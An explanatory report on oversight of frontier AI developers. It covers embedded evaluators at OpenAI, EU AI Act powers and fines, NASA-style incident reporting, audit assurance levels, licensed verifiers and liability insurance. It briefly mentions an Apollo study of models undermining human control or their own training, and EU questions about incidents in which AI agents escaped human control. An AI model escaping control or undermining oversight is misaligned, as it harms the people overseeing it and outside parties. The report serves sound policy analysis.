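On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, choosing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for different tasks. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control or their own training. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers.

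METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the task was narrower than METR had proposed, and the two had still not agreed on the scope of a second assessment.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can interview. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI called the projects a first phase, so later ones may be broader.

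Apollo's terms show how a company can control information without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

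The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of the report if Apollo can't prove it another way. Many people in the laboratory were not suspicious enough of silence, so Apollo may need to explain clearly what a refusal could mean.

Employees may also hesitate to speak. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information with outside collaborators. All three viewed the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Justified or not, the dismissals could discourage other employees from being open with an evaluator.

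### The next industry-wide round

In its May report, METR tentatively planned a similar exercise with AI companies in late 2026. METR's *Updates* listed no second industry-wide report as of 23 November. All the company assessments METR has published since the first report concern Anthropic or OpenAI. This does not show that Google or Meta has refused to take part again, since METR could be working with them privately, but so far only two of the original four companies have provided the deeper access.

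A second round would also need more evaluators if it involved access on the scale Anthropic now offers. Reuters reported in October that the parties were discussing a rule barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With separate teams of six, METR would need 24 people for four companies. It would also need permission for those teams to combine enough of their findings to write a single report.

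## How law compels or protects reporting

METR could examine unreleased models only because the companies gave it access. A state can also obtain private information by compelling a developer to answer and punishing false answers, or by promising not to punish people for what they report. Either way, people have to believe the state will keep its word once it has their answers. The EU has chosen to compel AI developers. The best-known example of protection from punishment is the system American pilots use to report their own mistakes.

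### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and do many other tasks. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 91* page, part of its online guide to the Act, describes the Commission's power to ask a company for its documentation on a model, or for anything else needed to judge whether the company is following the Act. The Commission has to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the company about the fines for a false answer. The company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

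If the answers are insufficient, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that can't see the tests will find it harder to prepare its next model to fail them.

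The Commission chooses the experts, either through a public call or directly from its scientific panel. They work on its behalf, and the regulation doesn't require the company to pay them. A company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it has no veto. When judging independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. That flexibility may be necessary because many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers.

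The experts must protect business secrets and maintain adequate security. *Article 78 Confidentiality*, another part of the Act, which Springlex reproduces unofficially, also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. But the Commission can still act on an honest answer before deleting it, so the ratchet effect remains.

Once formal proceedings begin, the Commission can require a company to justify each redaction and describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. METR had no comparable power when companies removed evidence from its reports.

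### What a false answer costs

The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignores a request, or refuses access to a model. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough for a fine, a company that has avoided learning about a problem may still be liable.

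The audit condition from the running example shows how much the maximum fine can deter. The share of lies the Commission must catch is again the cost of the truth divided by that cost plus the fine. With a fine of 3% of turnover, the results are:

| Cost of an honest answer, as a share of annual turnover | Share of false answers the Commission must catch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 6% | 67% |
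| 12% | 80% |

The fine therefore deters least when an honest answer would delay a company's most valuable model. The Commission also has to keep fines proportionate, so many would be below the maximum.

A ban can cost a developer more than a fine. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. If a developer would lose 3% of turnover by answering honestly, and expects that being caught lying would lead to a ban costing 6% of turnover on top of the fine, the Commission would need to catch 25% of lies to deter it, down from 50% without the ban.

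The Commission can also fine a developer for a lie told years earlier. It normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each new request for information in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in the EU's Court of Justice.

### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal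 investigation. The European Commission had said beforehand that technical discussions with companies would remain "a first tool of choice".

In early November, while still analysing the replies, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped human control. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

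A fine can make a company disclose only what it already knows. The Commission needs evaluations to find facts that nobody at the company has noticed, and its capacity to do them is limited. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

Evaluators that the companies find themselves therefore do much of the routine testing. The EU's code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, requires independent outside evaluations, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that this requirement also depends on whether companies can find qualified evaluators. The Commission's own experts check this system only if companies think there is a reasonable chance the Commission will use them.

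### A fixed audit in Illinois and a voluntary one in Washington

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named Illinois among a few states considering bills that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028.

A fixed schedule removes the temptation to skip an audit after the previous year's found nothing. If every developer has an audit every year, deterrence depends on how much the audits detect and how severe the consequences of a false report are.

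Auditors can be legally independent and still have a conflict of interest. Accountants who audit public companies meet the legal standard even though those companies pay their fees. An annual audit can also miss a great deal because AI developers constantly change their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

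The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that misled its auditor would face no enforceable penalty under the accord, though investors could sue if it had also misled them. Without a legal right to information, an external auditor can see only what the company agrees to show. METR was in the same position in its pilot.

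The accord could still put some pressure on companies. If five signatories publish an auditor's findings and the sixth doesn't, readers may suspect that the sixth is hiding something. This pressure depends on readers noticing that the sixth hasn't published, and participants in laboratory experiments often failed to notice when information was withheld.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

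In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes and offered them limited immunity. Many didn't trust the offer, because the agency reading the reports could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has aviation experts but no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports as an intermediary. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. The FAA provides most of the money but doesn't learn who has reported.

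When a report arrives, NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it. They then return a date-stamped strip with the reporter's name on it, keep no copy, and remove details that could identify the people or companies involved. For example, the public database gives the month of an event but not the day. NASA could not give the FAA the names even if the FAA later changed its mind and demanded them.

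FAA rules prohibit the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA may still learn about a violation some other way, such as from radar. In that case, the strip proves that the pilot filed a report, and the FAA waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

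- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record the violation. The immunity therefore protects people who make an occasional honest mistake, but not those who break rules deliberately or repeatedly.

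Suppose a suspension would do a pilot 10 units of harm, and the FAA has a 20% chance of discovering the mistake without a report. A pilot who stays silent suffers 2 units on average. One who confesses directly to the FAA, without immunity, would suffer all 10. Reporting to NASA does the pilot almost no harm and removes the risk of a suspension, so the pilot does better by reporting. The scheme works without audits because a pilot has little to gain by inventing a mistake.

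### What the reports cannot measure

NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. It warns users that the counts don't measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. In the example, immunity is worth 2 to a pilot with a 20% chance of being caught, and nothing to one whose mistake the FAA would never discover. Mistakes that the FAA could discover are therefore likely to be overrepresented in the reports.

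Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. If pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 30% of them, NASA receives 300 reports. If they make 800 the next year but report 45%, perhaps because new radar makes errors more likely to be discovered, it receives 360. Reports have risen by 20% even though errors have fallen by 20%. NASA can treat the number of reports as a minimum for the number of errors, and it can use the reports to learn how errors happen, but it can't use them to calculate an error rate.

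This limits a proposal in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* for an AI incident database modelled on the aviation system. The database is partly meant to give insurers the data on the frequency and size of losses that they need to set prices. Voluntary confidential reports could show insurers what kinds of failure to expect. To estimate frequency, insurers would also need mandatory reporting, or a count of incidents that doesn't depend on companies' willingness to report.

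Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI. Removing a name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about hundreds of agents attacking an outside platform would point to one of a few companies. The system would work better for employees' reports of small near misses, which many people at many companies could have written. If the same exclusions for accidents and crimes applied, a developer whose agents had broken into another company's computers might get no protection for reporting it.

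An AI version of NASA's reporting system could still help companies learn from each other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly. A neutral body could collect the information and pass on the lessons, as NASA does.

### Four levels of AI audit

An audit can go deeper than a voluntary report, but readers need to know how deep it went. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. A higher level doesn't mean the company is safer, because an auditor could conclude with very high confidence that its safeguards are poor.

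| Level | Typical length and rough cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
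| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's internal tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one the company released. At AAL-3, they can examine any system or decision, and they track the company's computing power to look for undeclared work. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections and several separate teams. Under the proposal, this level is for cases such as an agreement between the US and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

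The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as currently very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but gives early and late 2027 as possible dates for reaching them if investment begins soon.

The two levels available now assume that companies are not actively deceiving their auditors. Critics could object that whether this is true is what a regulator most needs to know. The labels at least make the assumption visible, since a regulator that sees "AAL-1" on a favourable report knows that the auditor has not ruled out a hidden model. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Companies would then have more to lose by refusing, even at the lower levels.

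Requiring more audits could also lower their quality, because stronger demand may encourage auditors to produce cheap, superficial work. The proposal acknowledges this risk and therefore suggests an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation.

### Licensed verifiers and the problem of who hires them

Dean Ball proposes that government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would satisfy the participation constraint by making it worthwhile for developers to join. Several bodies could compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

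In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball compares a transparency law without audits to a law that makes Walmart publish its income but gives nobody a way to check the figure. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for licensed verifiers as a way to separate roles, so that one body builds the system, another tests it and a third sets the standard.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes several ways legislators have begun to use outside verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

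The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. Keeping the roles separate doesn't solve this if the company being tested pays the tester. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do pay their auditors, so the comparison supports independent checks more than this way of funding them.

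Defenders can reply that a licensed verifier has more to lose than one client. Suppose each client would pay the same future fees. A verifier that gives an honest bad report loses that client. If it gives a false good report and the licensing authority finds out, it loses its licence and all its clients. With 20 clients, honesty is at least as profitable if the authority detects at least one false report in 20. With two clients, the authority has to detect half of them, and with one client it has to detect them all. Competition between verifiers could weaken the threat of losing a licence, because there are few frontier developers to divide among them.

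If the authority assigned the verifiers, a verifier would no longer lose its client by reporting honestly. In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together greatly reduced false reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy as alternatives, but recommends none of them for now because there is little evidence on how well they work. However, it requires that payment at AAL-3 come from someone other than the company.

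### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk would lose money if it got it wrong. In the earlier warranty example, the expected cost of incidents was 12 for a dangerous model and 0.4 for a harmless one. An insurer fooled into pricing a dangerous model as harmless would lose 11.6 on average, which gives it a reason to investigate. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but a lenient insurer would bear the losses itself.

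An insurer that covers several developers also has a reason to invest in safety measures that help them all. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from it than the house's owner does.

Insurance creates these incentives only if developers face liability. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without it. The insurance proposal is therefore in tension with Ball's, which offers developers protection from some lawsuits in return for certification. The two are compatible only where developers remain liable, since Ball's protection covers customers' misuse but not every kind of harm.

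Insurers also have little reason to care about losses beyond what they have agreed to pay. An incident that causes damage of 100 times the policy limit costs the insurer no more than one that just reaches the limit. If a developer insured itself through its own subsidiary, no outside money would be at risk. Trout (2024) notes that governments have covered other risks that private insurers could not, through reinsurance for terrorism and indemnities for nuclear operators. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses. The government would then carry the largest risks and would need its own reliable information about them.

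Insurers may also lack the data and technical skill to judge an unreleased model. CSIS recommends licensing independent verifiers as well as building the backstop. An insurer could hire a licensed verifier to examine a developer, then use the findings to set the premium. The verifier would work for a client that wanted an accurate result, at least for losses within the policy's limit.
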